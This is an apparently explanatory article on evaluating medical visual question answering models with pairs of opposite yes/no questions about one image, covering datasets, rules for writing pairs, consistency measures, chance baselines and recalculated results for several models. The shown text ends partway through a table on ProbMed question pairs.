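# Testing medical visual question answering with contradictory questions about the same image

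## What does it mean to ask contradictory questions about one medical image?

Medical visual question answering (medical VQA) is the task of answering questions about medical images. One way to test a computer model on this task is to ask it contradictory questions about the same image. For example, a tester shows the model a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia and asks, "Is this image abnormal?" Then, in a separate conversation, the tester shows it the same X-ray and asks, "Is this image normal?" The correct answer to exactly one of these questions is yes. If the model answers yes to both or no to both, the tester can tell that one of the answers must be wrong without knowing what the X-ray shows.

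Two yes/no answers can combine in four ways. For the patient with pneumonia they come out as follows:

| "Is this image abnormal?" | "Is this image normal?" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Both right |
| No | Yes | Both wrong, but compatible with each other |
| Yes | Yes | One right, one wrong; the answers contradict each other |
| No | No | One right, one wrong; the answers contradict each other |

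For a healthy patient's X-ray the results in the top two rows trade places, and the bottom two stay as they are.

The terms for these patterns come from work on optical illusions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests models with pairs of opposite questions about one picture, such as "same?" and "different?", and checks whether the answers are complementary (one yes and one no), whether or not they are correct. If complementary answers are both wrong, the pair is a coherent error. The model appears to have treated the questions as opposites but misjudged the picture, although coin tosses would also produce such a pair a quarter of the time. Two yeses or two noes are identical answers, which are the failure the test is designed to detect.

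### The task and its usual score

Most current medical VQA systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (Hartsock and Rasool, 2024) describes a common design in which one network turns the image into numbers, another does the same for the question, and a further component merges the two before a decoder writes the answer. This design does not force the answer to depend on the image, so if the wording of the question predicts the answer well enough during training, the model can learn to rely on the wording.

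Questions are either open or closed. An open question, such as "What abnormality is seen in the image?", calls for a phrase or a sentence. A closed question limits the answer to a few options, most often yes and no. Contradictory pairs use yes/no questions.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Mishra, Silpasuwanchai and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows*, reviewed 68 studies and found that about 85% treat the task as classification, where the model picks its answer from a fixed list. Accuracy is easy to compute for this kind of task, and related measures also work, such as the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. For free-text answers, researchers use measures such as BLEU, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference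 answer.

Accuracy scores each question separately, so a model that answers yes to both questions in a contradictory pair gets half marks. A model that gets both answers wrong scores zero, even though its answers are consistent with each other. Over any number of such pairs, a model that always answers yes has an accuracy of exactly 50%. A model that answers both questions correctly for half the X-rays and both incorrectly for the other half also scores 50%. To tell these two models apart, a tester has to score the two answers about each image together.

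### VQA-RAD and SLAKE

Two public datasets supply many of the images and questions for this kind of work. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) introduced VQA-RAD in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. It has 315 images, each from a different patient: 107 chest X-rays, 104 CT or MRI slices of the head and 104 CT slices of the abdomen. Fifteen clinical trainees wrote questions as they would ask a colleague, then reworded one another's, producing 3,515 questions. Typical examples are "Is the heart enlarged?" and "Does the liver look normal?"

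Of the questions that trainees wrote freely, 58% are closed, and nearly all of those are yes/no questions. The right answer is yes for 405 of them and no for 406, so always giving the same answer gains little. On the closed test questions, always answering yes scored 42.8% and always answering no scored 48.9% (the two do not add up to 100% because some closed questions offer other choices, such as left or right). The best model of 2018 scored 60.6%. When the same questions were scored with BLEU, however, always answering no ranked above every model.

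*SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021), the larger set, has 642 CT, MRI and X-ray images and 14,028 question-answer pairs in English and Chinese, of which 1,696 concern abnormalities. Doctors chose questions from templates or rewrote them. Some need only the image ("Does the image contain left lung?"), and others also need medical knowledge ("What is the function of the rightmost organ in this picture?"). Other entries, shown in the copy hosted on Hugging Face, include "Is the lung healthy?" and "Does the lung look normal?" A question's polarity is whether it asks about a state or its opposite. These two have the same polarity because both ask whether the lung is healthy. To make a contradictory pair, the tester would need to match one of them with a question of the other polarity, such as "Does the lung look abnormal?"

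Liu and colleagues balanced their answers by asking "Is this a study of the abdomen?" about equal numbers of abdominal and non-abdominal images. A contradictory pair instead reverses the wording of a question about the same image.

Both datasets are old by the standards of the field but remain in use. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates on the English part of SLAKE and the yes/no questions of VQA-RAD. It replaces VQA-RAD's official split between training and test questions because of data leakage, meaning that the model sees test material in training. This probably happens because Lau and colleagues drew their test questions at random from a set with about ten questions per image, so questions about the same image can end up in both training and test sets. SLAKE avoids this by splitting the data by image.

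A more basic complaint is that many of the questions are not diagnostic. Mishra and colleagues put nearly 60% of the question-answer pairs in the datasets they reviewed in this category, including questions about which type of scanner produced the image. It is not obvious how they would classify "Is this image abnormal?", because they count abnormality detection as diagnostic and closed questions as non-diagnostic. It seems fair to call it diagnostic, since a reader who cannot tell normal from abnormal films is of little use for anything further.

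### When should the answer change?

A change of answer between two questions means nothing until one knows how the questions relate.

"Is the heart enlarged?" and "Is cardiomegaly present?" must get the same answer, because cardiomegaly is the medical word for an enlarged heart. The best-scoring model of Lau and colleagues answered yes to one and no to the other for the same image. *PSF-Med* (2026) measures this error in medical VLMs as a flip rate, the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the model's yes/no decision.

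"Is this image abnormal?" and "Is this image normal?" contradict each other, so a model that gives the same answer to both fails the pair. A changed answer, or "flip", is therefore correct in work on contradictory questions but an error in work on paraphrased ones, which can confuse readers comparing papers. Neither test can replace the other. For example, a program that always answers yes has a perfect paraphrase flip rate of zero but fails every contradictory pair.

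Many other pairs of questions have no fixed relation. An X-ray may show fluid around the lung, air around the lung, both or neither, so any combination of answers to "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Is there a pneumothorax?" can be correct. Answering yes to both is not evidence that a model is inconsistent.

Some pairs of questions look contradictory but can correctly receive the same answer. "Is the left lung normal?" and "Is this image abnormal?" can both deserve a yes if the disease is on the right. "Is the lung healthy?" and "Is there pneumonia?" can both deserve a no if the patient has lung cancer instead, so only two yeses would be an error. Other questions are related in one direction. *Consistency-preserving Visual Question Answering in Medical Imaging* (2022) studies such relations in eye disease, linking a main question about the grade of diabetic macular edema (a swelling of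 the retina) to sub-questions such as "Are there hard exudates in the image?", about deposits that bear on the grade. Its training method encourages a model that gets the grade right to get the sub-questions right too, which is reasonable but doesn't require opposite answers.

### Shortcuts and answers that do not depend on the image

A model that answers yes to every question beginning "Is there" scores well if yes is the right answer to most such questions in a test. The opening words are then a shortcut, a cue that lets a model answer without doing the task that the test should measure. The model's answers are also image-independent, meaning they would be the same for any image.

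The example is barely exaggerated. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in a popular dataset of everyday photographs, always answering yes without looking at the image scored 87% on questions starting "Do you see a". The question writers could see the photographs, and people rarely ask about a clock tower when there is none. Balancing yes and no answers across the whole dataset does not solve this problem, because questions with one opening phrase can still have mostly yes answers and those with another mostly no, and a model can learn both patterns. The near-equal split of yes and no answers in VQA-RAD is therefore only partly reassuring, since the trainees who wrote its questions also had the image in front of them.

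A contradictory pair of questions exposes this shortcut immediately, because the model answers yes to both "Is there anything abnormal in this image?" and "Is there nothing abnormal in this image?"

A model can use a shortcut and still give answers that depend on the image, for example by treating a hospital's label in the corner of the film as a sign of illness. An image-independent answer can also be correct. If half the X-rays in a test are abnormal, always answering yes to "Is this image abnormal?" is right half the time. The direct way to test for image-independence is to change the image and keep the question the same, as *ModaLens* (2026) does. Under its default question wording, substituting the image changed the yes/no answer in 10.28% of cases, and in only 1.38% when the model also received a written report.

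### Where the method comes from

The test derives from work on question answering about everyday pictures, where the earliest tests changed the picture and kept the question. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found that answering yes to every yes/no question in a dataset of clip-art scenes scored 68%, and that a neural network given only the question scored over 78%. They had workers change each scene as little as possible to reverse the answer to its question. A year later, Goyal and colleagues balanced a dataset of photographs in a similar way. Because editing photographs was impractical, workers picked a similar photograph with a different answer. The winning model of a 2016 competition scored 60.4% on the old test questions but 54.2% on the balanced ones.

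From 2019, researchers tested models with sets of related questions about the same image. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, collected three human rewordings for each of about 40,000 questions. One model they tested answered 56.7% of individual wordings correctly but got all four wordings right for only 32.8% of questions. Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, grouped questions about one visual fact whose answers could differ. Their baseline model answered yes to both "Are mountains large?" and "Are mountains small?" The same year, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, in *Are Red Roses Red?*, generated questions whose answers followed from an answer already given. Their three models did worst when the implied answer was no because two options exclude each other, as when a room that is a bathroom cannot be a kitchen.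 The models were consistent in 42% to 50% of these cases, when guessing would give 50%. Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *VQA-LOL*, introduced the strict form of contradiction, in which a yes/no question and its negation must get opposite answers. They used only questions on which all the human annotators had agreed, about a fifth of the dataset.

Medical researchers had paired questions about the same image before most of this work. VQA-RAD's test set contains 151 pairs of an original question and its paraphrase, and in 2018 Lau and colleagues reported that one model behaved differently within 48 of them. That figure probably overstates the fault a little, since it includes a pair where the model answered "normal" to one wording of a question about a liver lesion and "no" to the other, which can mean the same thing. They also used the label "inversion" when one trainee's question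 was the reverse of a colleague's, as with "Are there abnormal findings in the lower lung fields?" and "Are the lower lung fields normal?" They used this label to grade agreement between the trainees, but used the paraphrases to compare a model's answers across matched questions.

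## How are the question pairs written and scored?

The questions in a contradictory pair must have opposite answers for every image a tester might show. Otherwise, a model can answer both correctly and still fail. A common mistake is to pair a question about general health with one about a single disease, such as "Is the lung healthy?" with "Is there pneumonia?" Similarly, if a heart is of normal size but has a calcified valve, the correct answer to both "Is the heart normal?" and "Is there cardiomegaly?" is no.

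"The heart is normal" and "the heart is enlarged" are contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. When two statements are contradictories, exactly one of them is true.

### Rules for writing a pair

The paraphrase benchmark *PSF-Med* has a rule that testers can adapt. It keeps a rewording only if both versions of the question would have the same yes/no answer for every possible chest X-ray. For a contradictory pair, the two answers have to be opposite for every possible image. In practice this gives a short checklist:

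1. Look for a counterexample, meaning any image, however rare, for which both questions deserve the same answer.
2. Keep the subject the same in both questions, including the organ, the side of the body and whether the question is about the image or the patient.
3. Reverse one thing only, if possible by exchanging a single word, such as "normal" for "abnormal" or "present" for "absent".
4. Use the same definition of "normal" in both questions, and state it if there is any doubt.
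5. Choose images that a competent reader could settle either way.
6. Check that yes and no are both sensible replies to each question.
7. Have a clinician read the final list.

The last step matters even if a language model has already screened the questions. In *PSF-Med*, GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and GPT-5-mini applied the equivalence rule, rejecting 93.3% of the paraphrases built on negation. Some of the rejects were presumably true opposites that would have made good contradictory pairs, but questions can differ in meaning without being opposites. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked a sample of 500 of these verdicts and disagreed with 42, or about one in twelve.

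The table shows some flawed pairs and a possible correction for each.

| Flawed pair | An image that breaks it | Corrected pair |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the heart normal?" / "Is there cardiomegaly?" | Normal-sized heart with a calcified valve: no to both | "Is cardiomegaly present?" / "Is cardiomegaly absent?" |
| "Are both lungs normal?" / "Are both lungs abnormal?" | Disease in one lung: no to both | "Are both lungs normal?" / "Is at least one lung abnormal?" |
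| "Does the patient have pneumonia?" / "Is this image free of pneumonia?" | Early pneumonia that does not show yet: yes to both | "Does this image show signs of pneumonia?" / "Is this image free of signs of pneumonia?" |
| "Is there a pneumothorax?" / "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?" | Film taken lying down, where a small one can hide: no to both | "Is a pneumothorax visible?" / "Is the image free of any visible pneumothorax?" |
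| "Are there any clinically significant findings?" / "Is this scan within normal limits?" | Harmless cyst: no to both | "Is this scan outside normal limits?" / "Is this scan within normal limits?" |

The two questions in the pneumothorax example are easy to mistake for a contradictory pair because they usually get opposite answers. *PSF-Med* excludes such pairs from its paraphrases because a yes to "Is there X?" is consistent with a no to "Can X be ruled out?" But the second question is about how certain the reader can be, so a careful reader who sees no pneumothorax on a poor film could answer no to both.

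### Two sets of published templates

Existing datasets contain suitable question wordings but not ready-made pairs. In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled MedAD-38K, a set of 38,422 medical images, and wrote ten templates for asking whether an image is abnormal. For seven of them, including "Is there an anomaly present in the image?" and "Does this scan reveal any signs of pathology?", the correct answer is yes when the image is abnormal. For two others, "Does the anatomy in this image appear to be unremarkable?" and "Is this scan considered to be within normal limits?", the software reverses the correct answer, so a healthy scan gets a yes.

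The tenth template is "Would you classify this scan as normal or abnormal?" According to the paper, all the abnormality questions come with the options Yes and No, neither of which answers this one. The question-writing rules in *OpenMedReason* (2026) avoid this by reserving Yes and No for questions about whether a specific statement or feature applies, and using the options Normal and Abnormal when the model has to choose between the two. A question in that format can't be half of a contradictory pair, but it is useful as a third question because it shows which diagnosis the model picks when it can't answer Yes.

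MedAD-38K uses one randomly chosen template per image, so no image gets both polarities. A tester could easily ask two questions about each image instead, but drawing them at random from the ten templates would be a mistake because the templates aren't all interchangeable. "Are there any clinically significant findings visible?" is narrower than the others, as the cyst in the table shows, although Zhang and colleagues describe the templates as semantically equivalent.

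The second set comes from *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026), which generated questions about CT and MRI images. Its four abnormality templates are "Is this image abnormal?", "Is there an abnormality present?", "Does this scan reveal any abnormalities?" and "Does the {anatomy} look abnormal?", where software fills in the body part. In all four, "yes" means abnormal. To make pairs, a tester would add "Is this image normal?" to the first and "Is this image free of abnormalities?" to the second and third. The fourth needs a partner about the same body part, such as "Does the knee look normal?" for "Does the knee look abnormal?"

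For each image in its test set, the dataset also pairs a question about a disease for which the recorded answer is yes with a question about a disease for which it is no. A model that always answers yes will get one of these wrong, as it would with a contradictory pair, but here the error is a false alarm because the two yeses don't contradict each other.

### What counts as normal?

A chest X-ray may show clear lungs and a pacemaker. A radiologist asked whether it is normal might say no because of the pacemaker. If asked on another day whether it is abnormal, the same radiologist might also say no because there is no disease. Neither answer involves misreading the image or the question. Old fractures and age-related changes cause the same difficulty.

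Datasets define "abnormal" by rules that a model has no access to. *RadImageNet-VQA* counts post-operative states and degenerative changes as pathology, so a knee with a successfully repaired ligament is abnormal. In MedAD-38K, the 300 abnormal images from one collection of breast tissue include 100 labelled benign. If the software picks the question template about clinically significant findings for one of these 100, the recorded answer is yes, which many doctors would dispute.

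*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), which tests models on rare anatomical variants, has a related problem. One of its tasks asks "Can you see anything atypical in the attached medical image?" about every image. The comparison images are typical in the body part being tested but may contain unrelated findings, so a yes that is marked wrong could be right for another reason. To catch answers based on unrelated findings in the atypical images, the researchers asked for a justification of each yes and had GPT-5 judge whether it described the variant. Justifications would also help with contradictory pairs, because a tester could see whether the model used a different definition of normal for each question. "Atypical" is also a poor opposite for "healthy", because a person born with one kidney can be both.

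If a model's definition of "normal" differed from the dataset's but stayed the same for both questions, its accuracy would fall, but it would not give both questions the same answer. However, the model may use different definitions when the questions are asked in separate conversations. The simplest fix is to begin both questions with the same sentence, such as "Treat medical devices, healed fractures and changes expected for the patient's age as normal." The tester must then label the images by the same rule, which may require rechecking the films or reports.

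### Uncertain labels and poor images

If an X-ray is too dark to read, the best answer to both questions is "I can't tell". The patient either has the disease or doesn't, but nobody could tell which from the X-ray, so it makes little sense to require a yes to one of the questions. The same goes for an X-ray on which experienced radiologists disagree.

One solution is to use only images on which several radiologists agree, much as Gokhale and colleagues did with their annotators. But this probably leaves the easier images, making models look more consistent than they would be in a clinic. It seems better to keep the uncertain images as a separate group. Two firm yeses about an uncertain image still contradict each other, but two noes may only reflect a lack of support for either description.

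Labels can also be systematically wrong. RadImageNet, the image collection behind *RadImageNet-VQA*, gives each image a single pathology label, so a scan labelled "gallstone" may also show a kidney lesion that the dataset doesn't record. If a tester asks whether a kidney lesion is present and whether it is absent, the questions still contradict each other, but both recorded answers are wrong. A model that answers both questions correctly will score zero on the pair. Questions about whether the whole image is normal largely avoid this problem, because one recorded disease is enough to make the image abnormal.

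The images in that dataset are single slices from three-dimensional scans. A slice may look normal even if there is a tumor a few centimeters away, which is another reason to ask about the image rather than the patient.

### The four measures

The formulas come from VI-Probe, the set of optical-illusion tests in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* Suppose that the first question is "Is this image abnormal?" and the second is "Is this image normal?", and write yes as 1 and no as 0. Let *a* be the model's answer to the first question, *b* its answer to the second, and *y* the right answer to the first. The right answer to the second is then 1 − *y*. Each measure is the share of all pairs that meet a condition:

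| Measure | Condition | Name in VI-Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary-answer rate (*C*) | *b* = 1 − *a* | Polarity-Flip Consistency |
| Pair accuracy (*P*) | *a* = *y* and *b* = 1 − *y* | Polarity-Flip Accuracy |
| Identical-answer rate (*I*) | *b* = *a* | Template Fixation Index |
| Coherent-error rate (*E*) | *b* = 1 − *a* and *a* ≠ *y* | Coherent but Wrong |

Complementary answers are either both right or both wrong, so *C* = *P* + *E*. In all other pairs, the two answers are identical, so *I* = 1 − *C*, and *P* + *E* + *I* = 1. Since *C* and *I* can be calculated without knowing the right answers, a hospital could calculate them on its own unlabelled images.

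Two of the paper's terms can mislead. It puts these measures under the heading "Paraphrase-pair consistency", but the questions are opposites, not paraphrases. Outside the experiment on opposite questions, it also uses "accuracy" to mean pair accuracy. A reader who takes a figure near 50% for the usual per-question score would think the model was just guessing, but independent random guesses would give a pair accuracy of only 25%.

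### What would guessing score?

Suppose a tester shows 50 abnormal and 50 normal images and asks both questions about each, making 100 pairs, or 200 questions in total. The table gives the results for five ways of answering that ignore the image. The coin-toss figures are averages, and in a test of this size chance could move them by several pairs either way.

| Way of answering | Questions right (of 200) | Both right | Both wrong | Yes to both | No to both |
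|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always no | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One coin toss per question | 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| One coin toss per image, with opposite answers | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "abnormal", with opposite answers | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

All five have an accuracy of 50% on single questions. A model that always gives the same answer has a pair accuracy of 0% and an identical-answer rate of 100%. If a model tosses a coin separately for each question, the four combinations of answers are equally likely. One is right on both questions and two are identical, so pair accuracy is 25% and the identical-answer rate is 50%. A model that makes one guess about the image and answers both questions consistently with it has a pair accuracy of 50% and an identical-answer rate of 0%.

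*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) audits eight models and finds one that answers yes to every question, whatever the X-ray shows. Answering this way scores 100% on the part of the paper's test where every finding named in a question is present.

Adding the opposite question for each image removes the advantage of always answering yes. In the test set of *RadImageNet-VQA*, 71.9% of images are abnormal and "yes" means abnormal in every abnormality question, so always answering yes would score 71.9%. Only one of the twelve models from 2024 and 2025 that Butsanets and colleagues tested without further training did better, with 74.4%. If the test set also included the opposite question for each image, always answering yes would score 50%.

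As the last row of the table shows, adding the opposite question doesn't stop a model from getting credit for calling every image abnormal. If the model does so without contradicting itself, its pair accuracy equals the share of abnormal images, which would be 71.9% on the *RadImageNet-VQA* images. A tester therefore needs about equal numbers of normal and abnormal images, or should report pair accuracy separately for the two groups.

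A fair coin is also too simple a baseline for a model that prefers one answer. Suppose the model says yes to any question with probability *p*, independently each time. Its identical-answer rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and its pair accuracy is *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.8, these are 68% and 16%. So a model that answers at random with a strong preference for yes can have an identical-answer rate well above 50% without always repeating itself.

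Ordinary mistakes also produce identical answers. If a model gets each question right 80% of the time and its errors on the two questions are independent, it will get both right in 64% of pairs, both wrong in 4%, and exactly one right in 32%, which means it gives identical answers in 32% of pairs. If the errors aren't independent, the rate at 80% accuracy can range from 0%, when the model always gets both questions in a pair right or both wrong, to 40%, when every error falls in a different pair. In general, a model with accuracy *A* can't have an identical-answer rate above 2 × (1 − *A*), so a model with 95% accuracy can't exceed 10%. An identical-answer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

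### Recovering the identical-answer rate from published results

Many papers report accuracy on single questions and on pairs, but not how often a model gave the same answer to both questions in a pair. Readers can calculate this from the two accuracy figures if the correct answers in every pair are opposite and every reply can be read as yes or no.

A pair with both answers right contributes two correct answers. A pair with identical answers contributes exactly one, and a coherent error contributes none. With *N* pairs there are 2*N* questions, so single-question accuracy is:

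*A* = (2*PN* + *IN*) / 2*N* = *P* + *I*/2

Rearranging gives:

*I* = 2 × (*A* − *P*)

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and gets both right in 55% of pairs, its identical-answer rate is 2 × (70 − 55) = 30%. The remaining 15% of pairs are coherent errors.

Some papers also report accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. Readers can then calculate how often a model answers yes to both questions in a pair and how often it answers no to both. A model that answers yes twice gets only the yes question right, so the share of pairs with two yeses is the accuracy on yes questions minus pair accuracy. Likewise, the share with two noes is the accuracy on no questions minus pair accuracy.

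Even without pair accuracy, a model's separate scores on yes and no questions show the minimum share of pairs for which it said yes to both. On *RadImageNet-VQA*'s questions about particular diseases, the model InternVL3.5-8B scored 85.9% when the right answer was yes and 27.8% when it was no. If all its replies were readable, it wrongly said yes to 72.2% of the questions whose answer was no. Each image had one question of each kind, so it must have said yes to both for at least 58.1% of images (85.9 + 72.2 − 100). The paired questions asked about different diseases, so a yes to both is a false alarm rather than a contradiction, but the same calculation would apply to contradictory pairs.

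The two accuracies in the formula have to cover the same pairs, with no unpaired questions in the single-question figure. If both are rounded to whole percentages, the result can be off by up to two points, because the formula doubles the rounding error. The most serious problem is unreadable replies that the researchers marked as wrong. Imagine 100 pairs in which 40 have both answers right, 20 have identical answers, 10 are coherent errors and 30 have one right answer and one unreadable reply. Single-question accuracy is 65% and pair accuracy is 40%, so the formula gives 50% instead of the true 20%, because it counts every pair with exactly one answer marked right.

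### Asking the questions

Each question needs its own conversation. If both are asked in the same one, the model's first answer becomes part of the input for the second question, and the model can produce a consistent pair by reversing that answer without using the image again. It might also treat the second question as a hint that its first answer was wrong. The tester should turn off any memory between conversations and use the same image file, resolution and instructions for both questions.

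Zhang and colleagues shuffle the lettered options, so A sometimes means Yes and sometimes No. This is sensible for single questions, but it can hide a failure in pairs. If the order differs between the two questions, a model that always picks A will answer Yes to one and No to the other, as a correct model would. If the order is the same, it will give both questions the same answer, which exposes the failure. The safest approach is to keep the order the same within a pair, then repeat the pair with the order reversed.

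Most language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Greedy decoding reduces this variation by always choosing the most likely next word. *PSF-Med* uses greedy decoding for the models it runs locally, and the most predictable settings available for those it accesses through a company's servers. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* uses the default settings for models whose companies don't let users control the randomness. A single run with default settings can't show whether two identical answers reflect consistent behavior or chance.

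A test can also ask each question several times, as Zhang and colleagues did with five runs per model. For contradictory pairs, it is useful to record the proportion of each answer as well as the majority answer. Suppose a model answers yes to "Is this image abnormal?" in nine runs out of ten and yes to "Is this image normal?" in eight. The chance that one run of each gives the same answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, so the contradiction is fairly stable. If the model answers yes to each question in five runs out of ten, the chance is 50%, but two runs of the same question also give different answers half the time. That model is better described as undecided about the image than as treating opposite questions alike.

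### Hedged and unreadable answers

Models don't always answer yes or no, even when told to. In *PSF-Med*, between 3.2% and 8.7% of replies were unusable, depending on the model. They included hedges such as "possibly" and "cannot determine", refusals, and general remarks about medicine. The benchmark also excludes replies such as "Yes, there is no pneumothorax", where the first word contradicts the rest of the sentence.

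A larger share of pairs than of single replies is lost, because one unusable reply makes the whole pair unusable. If 8.7% of replies are unusable and these occur at random, about 16.6% of pairs are lost. They probably don't occur at random, since hedged replies may be more common on difficult images, so dropping these pairs could make the remaining test easier. A tester can show how much the unusable pairs could change the result by giving a range. If 12 of 100 pairs are unusable and 22 of the other 88 have identical answers, the rate of identical answers among usable pairs is 25%. The rate for all 100 pairs lies between 22% and 34%, depending on what the missing replies would have been.

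A hedge differs from a reply that software can't read. Answering "I can't tell" to both questions is consistent, and it is the best answer for a blurred film. It makes sense to count such pairs separately. Hedging on one question and answering the other firmly is harder to classify, but it isn't strictly a contradiction.

Scoring software can also create contradictions by misreading answers. *PSF-Med* searches for keywords, counting "present" and "visible" as yes and "absent" and "not seen" as no. This works for questions about whether a disease is present. But if the question is "Is this image normal?" and the model replies "An abnormality is present", the same rule would record a yes when the answer is no. The opposite question would still be scored correctly, so two consistent answers would both be recorded as yes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* avoids this by instructing models to put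 their reasoning in one marked section and only a 1 for yes or a 0 for no in another. A tester should still read a sample of replies, because the reasoning may not match the digit.

### Reporting both kinds of identical answer

The identical-answer rate adds the pairs a model answers yes to twice and the pairs it answers no to twice. The two counts are more useful separately because their sum can hide a large difference between models. One model might answer yes to both questions in 40% of pairs and never answer no to both, while another does each in 20%. Both have a rate of 40%, but only the first clearly favors yes. If a clinic asked only "Is this image abnormal?", the first model would call the image abnormal in all of these pairs, many times wrongly, while the second would call it normal in half of them, including for some patients who are ill.

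If testers can access the model's probabilities, they can get more detail than the answers alone provide. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before writing one. Subtracting the log probability of "no" from the log probability of "yes" gives a margin that is positive if the model favors yes and negative if it favors no. *PSF-Med* uses this kind of margin to study why rewording a question changes an answer.

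In a contradictory pair, *m*₁ is the margin for the "abnormal" question and *m*₂ is the margin for the "normal" question. Half their difference, (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/2, measures how far the model favors "abnormal" over "normal". Half their sum, (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/2, measures how far it favors yes regardless of the question. The model gives both questions the same answer whenever the half-sum is larger in absolute value than the half-difference.

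Suppose the margins are +3 for the "abnormal" question and +1 for its opposite. The model answers yes to both, with a lean of 2 toward yes and 1 toward "abnormal". The stronger lean toward yes hides the lean toward "abnormal" if we look only at the answers. If both margins were +2, the model would have no lean toward "abnormal". Neither result shows whether the model used the image, since a model could favor "abnormal" for every picture.

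The method can't be used on some commercial models because they don't reveal their probabilities. Where it can be used, the tester has to add up the probabilities for the variants of each answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". If a model writes out its reasoning first, the margin for the final word depends on that text and may be very large even when another run would have reached the opposite conclusion, so repeated runs are a better guide for such models.

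## How often do models give the same answer to opposite questions?

Models give the same answer to opposite questions almost never in some published tests and almost always in others. In a 2024 test on radiology images, GPT-4o gave identical answers in about 30% of question pairs, while a small medical model did so in about 80%. On optical illusions, the newer GPT-5 gave identical answers in fewer than 8% of pairs. The prompt can matter as much as the model. One medical model's rate of identical answers seems to have gone from 0% to 94% when researchers left out the instruction "Answer in one word".

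The medical rates in this section are calculations from published accuracies, not figures that the researchers reported.

### Opposite questions about VQA-RAD images

*Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) is the first large medical study of paired questions. It introduces a dataset called ProbMed, but its smaller experiment on VQA-RAD is closer to a test with contradictory pairs. For each of 118 test questions whose correct answer was yes, the researchers wrote a partner question by hand, with no as its correct answer. Many of the partners negate the original question.

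Twelve models, all released before 2025, answered the 236 questions. The last two columns of the table come from the formula *I* = 2 × (*A* − *P*) and are not in the paper.

| Model | Single questions right | Both right | Identical answers (calculated) | Both wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.91% | 55.08% | 30% | 15% |
| Gemini Pro | 63.13% | 44.91% | 36% | 19% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 66.10% | 46.61% | 39% | 14% |
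| GPT-4V | 58.47% | 33.89% | 49% | 17% |
| RadFM | 67.79% | 38.98% | 58% | 3% |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 48.30% | 15.25% | 66% | 19% |
| CheXagent | 55.50% | 21.18% | 69% | 10% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 44.06% | 8.47% | 71% | 20% |
| Med-Flamingo | 61.01% | 25.42% | 71% | 3% |
| LLaVA-v1 | 62.28% | 25.42% | 74% | 1% |
| BiomedGPT | 56.35% | 17.79% | 77% | 5% |
| LLaVA-Med-v1 | 43.22% | 3.38% | 80% | 17% |

The first two columns count the same answers to the same 236 questions and differ only in the scoring rule. Yan and colleagues describe the gap between them as a drop in accuracy caused by the added questions, but even coin tosses would score 50% in the first column and 25% in the second. The gap is still informative because it equals half the identical-answer rate.

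GPT-4o got both answers right in 65 pairs, gave the same answer twice in 35 and got both wrong in 18. With so few pairs, chance alone leaves its identical-answer rate uncertain, within a range of about 22% to 38%. At GPT-4o's accuracy, independent errors on the two questions would have produced identical answers in at least 42% of pairs. GPT-4o therefore seems to have treated many of the questions as opposites, though far from all of them. GPT-4V gave identical answers in 49% of pairs, the rate expected from independent errors.

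LLaVA-v1, by contrast, got 89 of the 236 questions wrong, and 87 of those errors were in pairs where it gave the same answer to both questions. GPT-4V got both answers right in more pairs than LLaVA-v1 did, even though its single-question accuracy was lower (58% versus 62%).

The results don't show whether a model said yes twice or no twice. Some models gave unreadable replies or refused to answer, so the calculated rates are upper limits. This may matter most for the three models that scored below 50% on single questions, since always giving the same answer would have earned them exactly 50%.

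The design also has a weakness that could make models look better than they are. The correct answer is yes for every original question and no for every partner. A program could get many pairs right without an image by answering no whenever a question contained a word such as "not" or "absent" and yes otherwise. Including original questions whose correct answer is no would have prevented this.

### Why most ProbMed pairs are not contradictory

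ProbMed is much larger, with 57,132 questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Most of the images come from figures in biomedical papers, and GPT-4 extracted the findings and their positions from the captions. The other 1,760 images are chest X-rays from a public collection. Two reviewers with medical training checked 1,090 of the questions and judged 97.79% of them correct.

Software wrote a question with the answer yes for each recorded fact, then made a partner by swapping in something else at random. The partner's answer is no for that particular image, but the two questions aren't opposites. These examples are from the paper:

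| Subject | Question with the answer yes | Question with the answer no | When both deserve the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | "Is this a CT Scan?" | "Is this an MRI?" | No to both for an X-ray |
| Organ | "Does this show a Brain?" | "Does this show an Abdomen?" | No to both for a chest image |
| Finding | Is an expansive lesion present? | Is a certain kind of calcification present? | Yes to both if the patient has both, no to both if neither |
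| Position | Is the lesion in the right temporal lobe? | Is it in the right thalamus? | Yes to both if it extends into both, no to both if it is elsewhere |

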